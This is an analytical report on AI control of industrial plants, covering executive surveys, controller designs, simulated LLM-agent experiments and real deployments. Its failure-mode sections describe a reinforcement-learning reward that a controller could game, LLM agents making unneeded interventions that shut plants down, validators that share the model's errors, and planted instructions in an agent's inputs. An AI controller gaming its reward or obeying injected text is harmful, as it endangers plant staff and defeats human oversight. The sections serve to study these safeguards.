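| Opinion of autonomous grids | Siemens, 2025 | 241 energy executives | 63% said benefits outweigh costs; 62% called their region ready |
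| Opinion of AI in general | Cisco, 2026 | Just over 175 utility decision-makers | 84% said benefits outweigh risks |
| Preparation for failure | Grant Thornton, 2026 | Manufacturers (number not given) | 7% had a tested AI incident plan |

Comparisons are safest within a single survey, where the same people answered the same question. Yokogawa's 19% and 64% show that its respondents expected most of the change to come after 2023. S&P's 34% and 26% show that energy companies dropped more of their AI projects than companies in general.

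The surveys are most comparable on full autonomy by 2030, which 64% expected in Yokogawa's 2020 survey and almost half expected in Schneider's 2026 survey. The lower figure may reflect reduced ambition, but it could also come from differences in the samples or scales, since Yokogawa's sample also included drug makers and its level 5 extends to supply chains.

Energy executives in Siemens' survey were 21 points less likely to approve of autonomous grids than utility decision-makers in Cisco's survey were to approve of AI, a gap too large to be chance. Siemens mentioned costs in its question, while Cisco mentioned risks. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that people who are enthusiastic about AI also want to let it act alone.

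In three surveys with different sponsors and questions, North American respondents gave lower answers than those in Asia. In 2019, North American executives were much less likely than those in Asia-Pacific to expect AI control. In 2020, 58% of Yokogawa's North American respondents expected full autonomy within ten years, compared with 71% in Asia-Pacific. In 2026, Jenkins reports, Schneider's North American respondents rated themselves at 3.31 and those in Asia and the Gulf states at 3.78. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect real differences between plants or a greater readiness in some countries to give high answers on any scale.

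### Have safety and security stopped being barriers?

In 2019, Siemens' respondents expected that by 2022 far fewer companies would face safety risks as a major or moderate barrier, and that cybersecurity would be the most common barrier, at 46%. The 2026 figures appear to support that forecast. In Schneider's survey, 26% named cybersecurity as a barrier to autonomy, behind upfront costs (34%), legacy systems (30%) and organisational resistance (27%). In Cisco's survey, cybersecurity was the top obstacle to AI, at 41%.

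However, the two kinds of question would produce different percentages even if executives' views had not changed. Siemens had respondents rate eleven barriers separately, so one executive could rate all eleven as moderate. Cisco asked for the biggest obstacles, and the shares for its nine obstacles add up to 268%, so the average respondent picked fewer than three. A utility that still worried about cybersecurity, but more about three other things, might not have mentioned it. The barriers' ranking is a better guide than their percentages. Cybersecurity ranked first among Cisco's utilities, as the 2019 respondents had predicted for 2022, and fourth among Schneider's energy and chemical companies.

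Experience with AI doesn't seem to remove concern about cybersecurity. Among companies with mature AI, 83% told Cisco that cybersecurity was very important when deploying AI infrastructure, compared with 63% of all utility respondents. If the mature group consists only of utilities, it has about 30 members, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. A company with more AI connected to more equipment has more to protect. Among the utilities, 35% worried about attackers compromising their industrial control systems.

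Safety is harder to trace in the later surveys because physical safety is not among Cisco's nine obstacles or the five main barriers that Schneider published. In Schneider's British results, safety appears as a reason to adopt autonomous technology, with 48% of leaders citing increased safety risks if their companies fail to do so. They may be right, since autonomy can keep people away from dangerous equipment. But the same leaders could also have worried about what an autonomous controller might do, and these figures don't show whether that fear has faded as predicted.

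### Sponsors, samples and wording

Most of these sponsors sell the equipment or services that their surveys encourage companies to buy. This doesn't make the answers false, but a sponsor chooses the questions, the possible answers and the results to put in the headline. The problems that the surveys uncover often match what the sponsor sells:

- In Yokogawa's 2021 survey, the most common challenge was setting a clear roadmap to autonomy, which 47% ranked among their top three. In the announcement, Yokogawa (2022) stressed the importance of a roadmap and of "finding the right partner to develop it".
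- Cisco found that AI would require more reliable connectivity, according to 52% of utilities. It also asked which suppliers they trusted most for networks, and reported that Cisco came first.
- TCS found that few manufacturers had the data and systems they needed for AI, and offers to modernise them.

Grant Thornton has the opposite incentive to Schneider, because it advises on controls and benefits if they look weak. Its 7% figure is therefore as suspect as Schneider's 70%. S&P sells research rather than control systems, so it has less at stake either way, which is one reason to give its termination rate more weight.

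The choice of respondents probably adds to the optimism. In Yokogawa's 2021 survey, 0% of respondents said their companies were not considering autonomy, whereas 7% had reported no plans for it in 2020. Yokogawa took the change as evidence of acceleration, but a likelier explanation is that Omdia mostly reached people who were already interested. Only about three in five of the 2021 respondents worked for companies that own plants. The rest worked for equipment makers and systems integrators, many of whom earn their living from automation. Yokogawa nevertheless describes the 51% who were extending autonomy as manufacturers.

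The respondents may also not be the people who know the plant best. In Cisco's survey, 40% worked in IT and 12% in operations or production. An IT director may know how many AI projects the company has but not whether the one on the boiler changes set points or only recommends them. Schneider's respondents were closer to the equipment, as they included plant managers (Soyka, 2026, *Global Autonomous Adoption*), but they were assessing their own organisations.

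The results become even less clear when they are retold, as happened with the 2019 survey. Automation World's *Digital Transformation is Considered Essential by Most Manufacturers, Report Finds* turned Rockwell's 34% of operations into 34% of manufacturers. If every manufacturer used AI in 34% of its operations, the share of manufacturers using it would be 100%. Schneider's releases list "organizational resistance" as a barrier for 27%, but in Soyka's article a Schneider executive calls it "resistance to AI", which is different because staff might resist a reorganisation without objecting to the software.

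### Why the forecasts matter even if they are wrong

Even so, the people who answered these surveys largely decide what happens. When Yokogawa asked in 2021 who made the final decision on autonomy in plants, the most common answers were the chief executive (38%), the chief technical officer (34%) and the chief information officer (31%). A control engineer might forecast more accurately when a refinery could run itself, but would not usually approve the budget to try it.

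Companies seem to be investing in line with their expectations, even when results are poor. In S&P's survey, only 43% of the previous year's AI projects were on track to pay for themselves within twelve months, yet energy companies still had ambitious plans to invest. Among the utilities in Cisco's survey, 80% planned to spend a larger share of their networking budgets on AI.

Executives also watch one another. Grant Thornton found that competitive pressure was the main reason for adopting AI at 45% of manufacturers. A survey that exaggerates autonomy can therefore help to increase it, because an executive who reads that a third of the industry is already fully autonomous has a reason to approve a project.

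Companies may invest in AI faster than they prepare for it. Industry Today's *Manufacturers Need An AI Control Tower*, which appears to draw on the Grant Thornton survey, reports that 79% of manufacturing boards had approved AI investments but only 42% of manufacturers had formal AI governance policies. A company could therefore give AI control of a furnace because it believed its competitors had done the same, without having practised taking back control.

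## How do AI controllers work, and how do they fail?

At least three different AI designs could control the cooling of the stirred-tank reactor, and they don't all fail in the same way. Most of the survey sponsors, however, asked about AI as if it were one technology. One design predicts the reactor's behaviour with a model learned from data and searches for the best settings. Another uses reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The newest uses an LLM agent, a large language model that plans and acts through software tools, to propose how to recover from a fault.

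### A learned model with an optimiser

Engineers start with records of what the reactor did in the past and a model with some adjustable numbers, which they write as θ. One of these might describe how easily heat passes through the tank wall. To fit the model, a program looks for the θ that makes its predictions match the records:

minimise Σ (Tₖ − T̂ₖ(θ))² + λ(θ − θ₀)²

Tₖ is the temperature the sensor recorded at time k, and T̂ₖ is the model's prediction for that time. θ₀ is the value engineers expect from the equipment's specifications, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises departures from θ₀. Without this penalty, the program might fit random noise in the records by choosing a physically absurd θ. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a line that pulls a continuous sheet of material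 over rollers. A neural network can replace the physical equations entirely, but the aim is still to shrink the prediction error.

An optimiser then uses the fitted model to choose the cooling flow F for each of the next few intervals:

minimise J = Σ [q(T̂ᵢ − T_ref)² + rFᵢ²]

subject to T̂ᵢ ≤ T_max and F_min ≤ Fᵢ ≤ F_max

J is the total cost. Its first part grows as the predicted temperature moves away from the target, T_ref, and its second part grows with the amount of cooling water. The weights q and r express how much the owner cares about each. The second line gives the constraints, which the optimiser may not break however much breaking them would reduce J. To pursue profit directly, engineers would replace J with costs minus revenue and keep the constraints.

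Suppose the target is 100 °C, the limit is 105 °C, q is 1 and r is 0.05. Looking just one interval ahead, the optimiser might compare these flows:

| Cooling flow (m³/h) | Predicted temperature (°C) | Temperature cost | Water cost | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 19 | 101 | 1 | 18.05 | **19.05** |
| 18 | 102 | 4 | 16.20 | 20.20 |

The optimiser would choose 19. If each further cut of one cubic metre an hour added another degree, a flow below 15 would break the temperature limit, and the optimiser would have to reject it even if water were very expensive. After sending the set point of 19 to the flow loop, the optimiser waits for a new measurement and solves the problem again. Repeating the calculation corrects many small errors, because if the tank is warmer than predicted, the optimiser increases the cooling at the next step. But the limit applies to the predicted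 temperature, and the real one may be higher.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning controller doesn't search through predictions while the reactor is running. It does its searching in advance. A training program tries out different cooling flows, usually on a simulated reactor, and gives each result a score, the reward. It keeps adjusting the controller's rule so that the total reward goes up. A plausible reward for each hour of operation would be:

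reward = vP − cF − w × max(0, T − 105)

P is the amount of product, v is its value, F is the amount of cooling water, and c is its cost. The last term is the safety penalty, which is zero up to 105 °C and grows by w for every degree above that.

How well the penalty works depends on w. Suppose that each extra degree raises output by €20 an hour. If w is €15, running at 110 °C earns €25 an hour more than running at 105 °C after the penalty, so training will push the controller towards the higher temperature. If w is €100, running at 110 °C loses €400 an hour by the same comparison. The penalty only discourages overheating, whereas the optimiser's constraint rules out any action predicted to cause it. Engineers can also add a fixed limit outside the learned rule, such as a minimum cooling flow.

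Training programs usually discount later rewards too, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. If the controller acts once a minute and γ is 0.99, a penalty eight hours away is multiplied by 0.99⁴⁸⁰, which leaves less than 1% of its full size. Training would then barely discourage a flow that saves water in the morning but lets deposits build up by night.

According to *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), process companies have made limited use of reinforcement learning because it needs a great many trials, a controller trained on one system may do badly on another, and the reward needs careful design.

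### An LLM agent with a validator

The other two designs mostly handle conditions that their designers or training data covered. An LLM agent is meant for the awkward cases, such as a fault that would otherwise send an operator to the manuals. On the reactor, recovery from fouling might go like this:

1. A monitoring program detects that the cooling valve is fully open and the temperature is still rising, and reports probable fouling.
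2. Other software collects the relevant facts about the plant, such as which set points the agent may change and which procedures apply, and puts them in the prompt.
3. The language model proposes an action, for example cutting the feed from 10 to 8 cubic metres an hour.
4. A separate program, the validator, accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. An accepted set point goes to the ordinary feed loop. After a rejection, the validator's reason goes into a new prompt and the model tries again. When the attempts run out, a fallback that engineers designed takes over.

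In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues write the check as z = V(x, a, K, M), where x is the plant's current state, a is the proposed action, K is stored knowledge about the plant and M is a model of the plant's behaviour. The action goes ahead only if z is "accept".

A symbolic validator checks the proposal against lists and rules. It would reject an order to open a valve that doesn't exist, or a feed rate outside the permitted range. This takes almost no time, but the validator doesn't calculate what the proposal would do. If the model responded to fouling by proposing a tank temperature of 90 °C, the validator might accept it because 90 °C is a permitted value, even though the cooling valve can't provide any more cooling.

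A simulation-based validator would catch that mistake. It copies the plant's current state into a digital twin (a simulation kept up to date with live data), applies the action there and runs the twin forward. This takes longer, so the agent has time for fewer attempts. Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend that the validator report which limit the proposal broke and by how much, since a bare rejection gives the model little information for correcting the proposal.

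*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging such proposals, assesses the recommended action separately from the diagnosis. A model may correctly identify fouling and still recommend an action that the evidence doesn't support, the procedures don't allow or the equipment can't carry out. Doing well on one of the framework's basic checks doesn't make up for failing another.

### What happened when researchers tested LLM agents

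Most of the 2025 and 2026 experiments used simulated plants. In one exception, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), agents controlled a real laboratory kit with two small heaters. The set-up allowed 30 seconds of planning for each decision because the model took time to reply. After a fixed number of attempts, the software applied the best action proposed so far. That policy is reasonable for a desktop heater but poor for a reactor, where the best of several bad proposals could be worse than doing nothing.

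The closest test to the reactor example is in *From Detection to Action*, in which Vyas and colleagues simulated a cooled stirred tank with three faults: fouling, a weak outlet pump and a cooling valve stuck almost closed. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini produced an action that passed the validator within the retry limit in 28 of 30 runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 23. A complete run took 43 to 52 seconds on average. In the detailed fouling example, the temperature rose past its normal safety threshold before the agent lowered it by cutting the feed.

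Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's failures occurred with the stuck valve, where it succeeded in only four runs. The validator kept rejecting its proposals until it ran out of attempts. GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries with the same fault but succeeded every time. The researchers counted a run as a failure whenever the fallback took over, even if the plant kept operating, so these rates measure the agent's performance rather than the safety of the whole system. In the test, the monitoring layer identified the fault for the agents, which made their task easier.

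The same researchers simulated a batch mixing unit with clogged pipes, leaks, faulty sensors and failing pumps. GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 runs that included a fault, and GPT-4o-mini handled 41. (The published totals, 60 and 51, appear to include ten runs without a fault.) GPT-4o-mini never failed to switch on required equipment. Its mistakes included starting the main pump when the plan specified the bypass.

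#### How much the validator helps

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared validators on a larger simulated plant, in which a heated reactor makes acetone and a distillation column purifies it. They wrote twenty scenarios with faults such as failed pumps, a leaking drum, a false pressure reading and a loss of condenser cooling, some in combination. With only its ordinary control loops and safety system, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios still ended in a stop when an agent was in charge of recovery.

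| Language model | No validator | Second call to the same model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, acting as often as every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, acting on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, acting on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, acting on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, acting on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

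The agents prevented more than half of the stops in most configurations, even without a validator. Almost every configuration failed to prevent a stop in the same seven scenarios. Four of those involved a loss of condenser cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits, so a validator could not have helped because the agent had no good action to propose.

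Validators helped most when the agent was weak or acted often. Llama, the smallest model, did nothing without a validator in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. With the rule-based validator, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The rules required the model to fill in a structured record of its evidence and reasons, which may have helped as much as the validator's rejections did. The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops is weak evidence.

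The simulation mostly rejected proposals that would not have restored normal operation within 30 minutes or would have led to a stop, while the rules mostly caught records that omitted procedure steps or cited evidence that wasn't in the plant's log. In a separate test with 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals, the rules blocked 12, including four proposals to bypass a safety function and six for emergency cooling or venting without the evidence to justify it.

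#### Comparison with conventional control

Simpler software can also prevent stops, which makes doing so with a language model less impressive. Alhazmi tested four configurations of larger language models on the simulated chemical plant described earlier, with 39 runs each. The basic loops alone kept the plant going in 24 runs. The language models kept it going in 37 to 39, while conventional advanced control and a script with nine rules for responding to alarms each did so in all 39. The plant also made 6% to 11% less product under the language models than under advanced control.

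The language models were much better than the script at diagnosing what had gone wrong. The main model's final diagnosis was correct in 26 of 39 runs, compared with three for the script. However, all the models tended to intervene unnecessarily. In 60 runs where the right decision was to do nothing, they intervened 40 times, and one of those interventions shut the plant down.

The validator contributed nothing measurable to the main model's success. Its simulation check rejected no proposals in 468 decisions, and the plant still completed all 39 runs when Alhazmi switched the validator off. This could mean that the model's proposals were safe, or that the validator checked for the wrong dangers.

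In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) found a sharper contrast when a language model set the purity targets of a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Compared with conventional predictive control, the accumulated error was no more than about 36% as large when the column had to move to a new target away from its usual operating point, but about ten times as large when it had to hold steady against a disturbance. On this evidence, a language model might help choose a new operating point for the reactor, but the existing controller should keep the reactor there.

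#### Manufacturing lines

On production lines, the agent usually has to put steps in order rather than adjust a temperature. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, reports that most of the plans could be carried out and most of the commands were correct in case studies and prototypes, but concludes that people still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

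*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes nine challenges for a production cell, with ten runs of each. The hardest involve equipment that reports success without doing anything. An assembly module reports that it has inserted the blocks when it hasn't, and the AI agents have to infer this from the quality inspector's results and send the work to another module. The published averages cover only successful runs, so they exclude the time the agents spent on failed runs.

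Li and colleagues used a language model in a safer role, tuning a conventional controller for the roll-to-roll line. In simulation, tuning cut the error in the material's tension by 56%, making it lower than with a standard predictive controller. The tuning values the model proposed took effect only after a simulated trial. The system has not yet been tested on a physical line.

### A faulty sensor

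Suppose the reactor's thermometer drifts and reads 95 °C when the tank is at 100 °C. All three designs would tend to reduce the cooling, which would be the correct response if the reading were accurate.

The usual defence is to compare each reading with the others. In a test on the simulated acetone plant, Vyas and Mercangöz made a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low, and statistical monitoring detected a fault within a minute because the reading no longer fitted the rest of the data. Identifying a fault is harder than detecting it. A blocked vent produced similar early symptoms, and the diagnosis software sometimes confused the two. When nobody corrected the false reading, a high liquid level in a different vessel stopped the plant about three hours later.

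The safety system's own sensors are the second defence. In this simulation they always measured the true pressure, but an owner can't count on that in a real plant. Two thermometers in the same tank, for example, could both read low if the same deposit covered them.

### Conditions missing from the training data

If the model has learned only from records of the reactor with a clean tank, it may predict 101 °C at a cooling flow of 19 when fouling has raised the true temperature to 106 °C. The optimiser would then let the reactor exceed its 105 °C limit while calculating a margin of four degrees. New measurements would show the higher temperature, but the model would still underestimate how much cooling each correction needs.

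Engineers can confine the AI to the range of its training data and return control to the old temperature loop outside that range. This safeguard can miss new conditions, because every reading may be within range while the combination is new. The records might include days with a high feed rate and days with warm cooling water, but no day with both. Li and colleagues propose watching for a decline in performance and refitting the model during scheduled downtime, which leaves the old model in use until then.

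A simulation-based validator has the same weakness. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a digital twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

### A reward that leaves something out

The reward given earlier counts product, cooling water and high temperature, but not the unreacted material in the tank. A controller could learn to avoid penalties by running the reactor cool while keeping the feed high enough to maintain output. The reaction would then lag behind the feed, and unreacted material would build up. The temperature readings would all look excellent until the cooling failed, when all that material could react at once.

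Engineers can add a penalty for unreacted material or, better, a fixed limit on it, but either fix requires someone to have anticipated the problem. Each penalty also needs a weight, and the €15 example showed that too small a weight can leave the dangerous behaviour profitable.

Language models receive no numerical reward while they run the plant, but the information they're given can have a similar gap. Alhazmi first gave the main model a summary that listed safety margins but didn't show how far the product was from its target. In one scenario the model took no action and left the product's composition 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the deviation to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points.

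### A reply that comes too late

An optimiser or a trained reinforcement-learning controller can usually finish its calculation well within the time a slow process allows. Language models are slower, especially when each proposal has to be simulated. In the acetone tests, the average decision time ranged from 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano without a validator to 405 seconds for Mistral with a simulation-based validator.

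Those delays didn't affect the results, because Vyas and Mercangöz stopped the simulated plant's clock while the agent was deciding. On a running plant, they could have mattered a great deal. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column failed, the plant stopped just under seven minutes later. Detecting that fault took about two minutes in a separate test. Mistral with the simulation then took an average of six and three-quarter minutes to decide, so a typical decision would have come after the plant had stopped. Alhazmi's experiment treated delays more realistically, since each action took effect three minutes late, although the delay was the same for every model.

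The standard defence is to leave fast control to conventional loops and use the language model as a slow supervisor. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends this arrangement. It treats a slow reply as a signal delay and a missing reply as a lost message, and engineers already have mathematical methods for both. After a lost message, the plant keeps its previous settings, which is safe only while they still suit the plant. If the cooling surfaces are fouling quickly, for example, the agent may have needed to change the feed rate.

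### A confident wrong answer

In one acetone scenario, a drum was leaking and GPT-5 nano, working without a validator, lowered the set point for the drum's level, so the control loop drew out more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. Giving the models more information did not reliably help. In a follow-up test, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini both still proposed drawing more liquid from a draining drum even after receiving the relevant readings.

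A validator can reject such proposals, but it can't supply better ones. For example, GPT-4o-mini needed a retry in six runs with the stuck cooling valve, and none of those runs recovered. A validator can also approve a series of steps that are harmless individually but not together. In Alhazmi's tests, GLM-5.2 made five approved changes in under six hours to a plant that needed none. Together they set off swings in the liquid levels that eventually emptied a vessel and shut the plant down. The validator checked only the six hours after each action, and the shutdown came almost seven hours after the last one.

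Another way to protect the plant is to limit the size of each change the language model can make. Du and Chan treat a wrong answer as a disturbance, like a gust of wind on an aircraft. If the model's set point is wrong by δ, and the control loop below it changes its output by at most L for each unit of set point, the output is wrong by at most L × δ. Suppose the model may move a reactor's temperature target by at most 3 °C, and the loop changes the cooling flow by at most 2 cubic metres an hour for each degree. A wrong answer can then shift the flow by at most 6 cubic metres an hour, and engineers could check in advance that the reactor can survive that. The argument doesn't cover a wrong choice between procedures, because such an error has no obvious size. Du and Chan describe the lack of formal stability proofs for these systems as the field's central open problem.

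The operator may be the last person able to stop a wrong answer before the safety system acts. *Risk Perception in Complex Systems* (Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan, 2025) analysed 30 official investigations of accidents at American process plants, none involving AI. It attributed about 77% of the failures to human factors, including overreliance on automation, passive monitoring and confusion about whether a system was in manual or automatic mode. Plausible explanations from a language model could make operators rely on automation even more and monitor it more passively.

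### A validator that shares the model's mistake

Suppose the validator uses a digital twin that assumes the reactor's cooling surfaces are clean, and the agent consults the same twin before proposing a cooling flow of 17. The twin predicts 103 °C, so the validator approves the proposal, but the real surfaces are fouled and the tank heats up to 108 °C. The validator's approval added no evidence because it relied on the same prediction the agent had used.

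The published experiments provide little evidence about this danger because Alhazmi, Rosenthal, and Vyas and Mercangöz all ran the check on an exact copy of the simulated plant. This gave the validator a more accurate model than any real plant could offer. Alhazmi did this deliberately so that any remaining failures would come from the agent's decisions or the design of the check. The results are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of how a real plant would perform.

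Asking a language model to check its own work carries a similar risk. In the acetone tests, adding a second call to the same model as a check increased the number of stops from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano when it acted often, and from 13 to 15 for Llama. The check approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. It made little or no difference in the other three configurations.

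One defence is to test each proposal on many versions of the plant, some with worse cooling than expected. Li and colleagues include such a check, which looks for the worst result within a chosen range of model errors. It fails if the real error lies outside that range. Widening the range makes the check safer but also makes it reject more good proposals.

Rosenthal's results show that strict limits can cause unnecessary interventions. His validator intervened 590 times in one set of tests, and in 534 cases the column's normal product specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so even sensible proposals could fail. The validator also corrected 318 harmful proposals, some of which may be among the 534. The reactor's validator would have the same problem if the reactor had to run at 105 °C and the limit was also 105 °C.

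The reactor's separate safety system remains the strongest defence, because it doesn't use the twin at all. But it acts late and stops production, so an owner who relies on it to correct the AI's mistakes will face shutdowns.

### Interference from outside

An attacker could cause several of these failures. An AI controller often needs more connections than an ordinary control loop, for example to a data store or to a language model on another company's servers, and each connection is a possible way in. Language models add another weakness, because text supplied as information can act as an instruction. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend a clear boundary between office and plant networks, and a record of every proposal and the information it was based on. The record helps investigators afterwards, but it won't stop a false reading or a planted instruction from influencing the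 next decision.

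## Has AI taken control of plant as executives expected?

A deployment counts here only if AI changes the settings of valuable equipment in routine use, not just in a trial, and without a person approving each change. Several companies had done this by September 2024, the deadline for Siemens' 2019 forecast. But most of the well-documented cases cover one unit of a plant, and there are far too few cases to suggest that half of large industrial companies had done the same.

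### Cooling Google's data centres

The earliest case began in 2016, before the survey, when Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. The operators learned from its recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying them out took too much of their time. They asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the resulting system, which by then controlled the cooling directly at several sites.

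The system is a learned model with an optimiser. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one that uses the least energy while satisfying its safety constraints. It drops any action whose effect it can't predict with enough confidence. The AI runs in the cloud, so a conventional control system at the data centre checks each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the older rules then take over.

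At launch, the cooling systems used 12% less energy for each unit of cooling than in the past. Nine months later the saving was about 30%. Neither figure covers the electricity that the servers use. Google gave up some possible savings by restricting the AI's operating range.

An executive who told Siemens in 2019 that AI would soon control a cooling system was predicting that an existing use of AI would spread.

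### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan is the best-documented case in the chemical industry. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company chose the column because it did not want to replace conventional controllers that worked, so it looked for a task that still kept operators busy. His account appears in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

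The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning. They compared its decisions with past operating data and trained it further when they couldn't explain its behaviour. The controller then recommended valve settings for the real column for six months, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.

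On 17 January 2022 the operators let the AI act alone, and it ran the column for 35 days. No one had to take over manually, and all the product met its specification. The AI moved the valves itself instead of giving set points to an ordinary control loop. Engineers had put fixed limits on its actions, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed on. Yokogawa (2022) adds that the two companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

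Yokogawa also reported that people had only needed to monitor the column during the five weeks. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls operators phoning to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had never thought of. They were presumably told not to, since nobody took over. The clean record therefore depended partly on staff trusting the controller enough to leave it alone. If they had been wrong, the safety system would have had to catch the mistake.

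The controller used about 40% less steam than operators had used to maintain the liquid level manually (Yokogawa, 2023), but this saving is a poor guide to the energy use of the whole plant. The controller worked despite outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year. It keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reduce that to 2%.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, eighteen months before Siemens' deadline. Sakura said that by 2026 it had been working for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. Those four years must include the trial, but the column passes the test whether AI control is dated from the trial or from formal adoption.

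Yokogawa's claim that the controller can handle changes to the plant is harder to judge. In 2023 the company said that the same model had stayed in use after changes made during a maintenance shutdown. Its later account describes a new version, modified by engineers, starting up after a scheduled shutdown in April 2022. These may be two different shutdowns. If they are the same one, the controller needed human help to keep working after it.

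### Larger units in Kawasaki and Saudi Arabia

The Japanese oil company ENEOS, which bought the Yokkaichi business in 2022, has a separate AI project with the software company Preferred Networks at its Kawasaki refinery. After a two-day trial in 2021 and further tests, the AI began running a butadiene extraction unit continuously in January 2023. ENEOS (2023) reports that the AI monitors 13 operating conditions, such as temperature and pressure, and adjusts nine valves at once.

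A year later ENEOS gave AI control of the unit that distils crude oil. This unit is far more valuable than one butadiene column because the rest of the refinery processes what it produces. The AI adjusts 13 valves to control 24 conditions, using as many as 930 sensors, and ENEOS (2024) says that it keeps the unit steady even when the refinery switches crude oils. This is harder than holding one level because a switch disturbs the whole unit.

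ENEOS says the AI runs both units more efficiently than people did, but its announcements give no figure for the improvement. They also don't describe the limits the AI works within or how operators can take over. The company's undated web page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation, so Kawasaki very probably meets the test. Kawasaki is weaker evidence than Yokkaichi on whether the AI does the job well.

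ENEOS planned to install its controllers at other refineries and later sell them to other companies. Progress may have been slow. *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026), an interview published by ENEOS Holdings, mentions maintenance AI at nine refineries, but its only example of AI operating a plant is at Kawasaki.

Yokogawa moved from one column to a whole treatment step at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several reinforcement-learning agents work together to remove acid gases. Aramco introduced them in three phases after training on a simulator. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports first results of 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. Operators still intervene, but much less than before. Aramco was still evaluating the system in October 2025, a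 year after Siemens' deadline, so Fadhili can't count towards the 2019 forecast, but it does show that AI control has spread to larger parts of a plant.

The most ambitious recent project is a control-room system that the American automation company Honeywell announced in June 2026. Its AI agents detect abnormal situations and act on the operator's behalf, and Honeywell demonstrated it at a Borouge International petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The head of Honeywell's process automation business said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but it isn't yet in routine control. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports that the demonstration was a proof of concept and that Borouge had yet to assess where else to use the system. Honeywell also says the system mixes recommendations with automated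 decisions, but not how many there are of each.

Chinese companies are working towards the same goal. In November 2026 the control-system maker SUPCON (中控技术, 2026) announced that its AI was helping Jingbo Petrochemical move towards autonomous operation. A company moving towards autonomy may still have operators approve every change.

The units at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili all separate substances. None is a reactor like the stirred tank with the cooling jacket, where a mistake can make the process heat itself. The staff at Yokkaichi would like to use the same AI next in the polymerisation plant, where butadiene reacts to form rubber, but expect this to be difficult. Years of success on a distillation column are encouraging, but they don't show that the controller could prevent a runaway reaction.

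### Driverless mine trucks

Mining companies have gone further than chemical companies in handing control of dangerous machines to automated systems. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia, the equipment maker Epiroc (2025) has converted all 78 haul trucks to run without drivers. The trucks navigate using a virtual map of the mine and exchange data with an operations centre in Perth, 1,100 kilometres away. According to Epiroc, the system has run continuously since July 2021, more than three years before Siemens' deadline.

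By October 2025 the trucks had moved more than 250 million tonnes. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that the total had passed 500 million thirteen months later. On those figures, the trucks moved about as much in those thirteen months as in the previous four years, so most of the growth came after the forecast period had ended.

It is debatable whether this is AI. Epiroc describes traffic management and on-board automation, and a truck could follow a map using rules that engineers wrote. Such a truck would still fit Siemens' loose definition of AI, but some of these trucks might not fit a definition limited to programs that learn their rules from data.

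The trucks are also the only equipment here that anyone has tried to count. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024) found 2,080 at surface mines worldwide, two months before Siemens' deadline. GlobalData's 2026 edition found 5,684 by July 2026. Both figures include trucks that are ready for autonomy but may still have drivers, so the number running by themselves is lower.

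China accounted for 91% of the worldwide increase. It had 562 of the trucks in July 2024, according to Mining Technology, and 3,843 two years later. Australia's total rose only from 927 to 1,024 in the first of those years.

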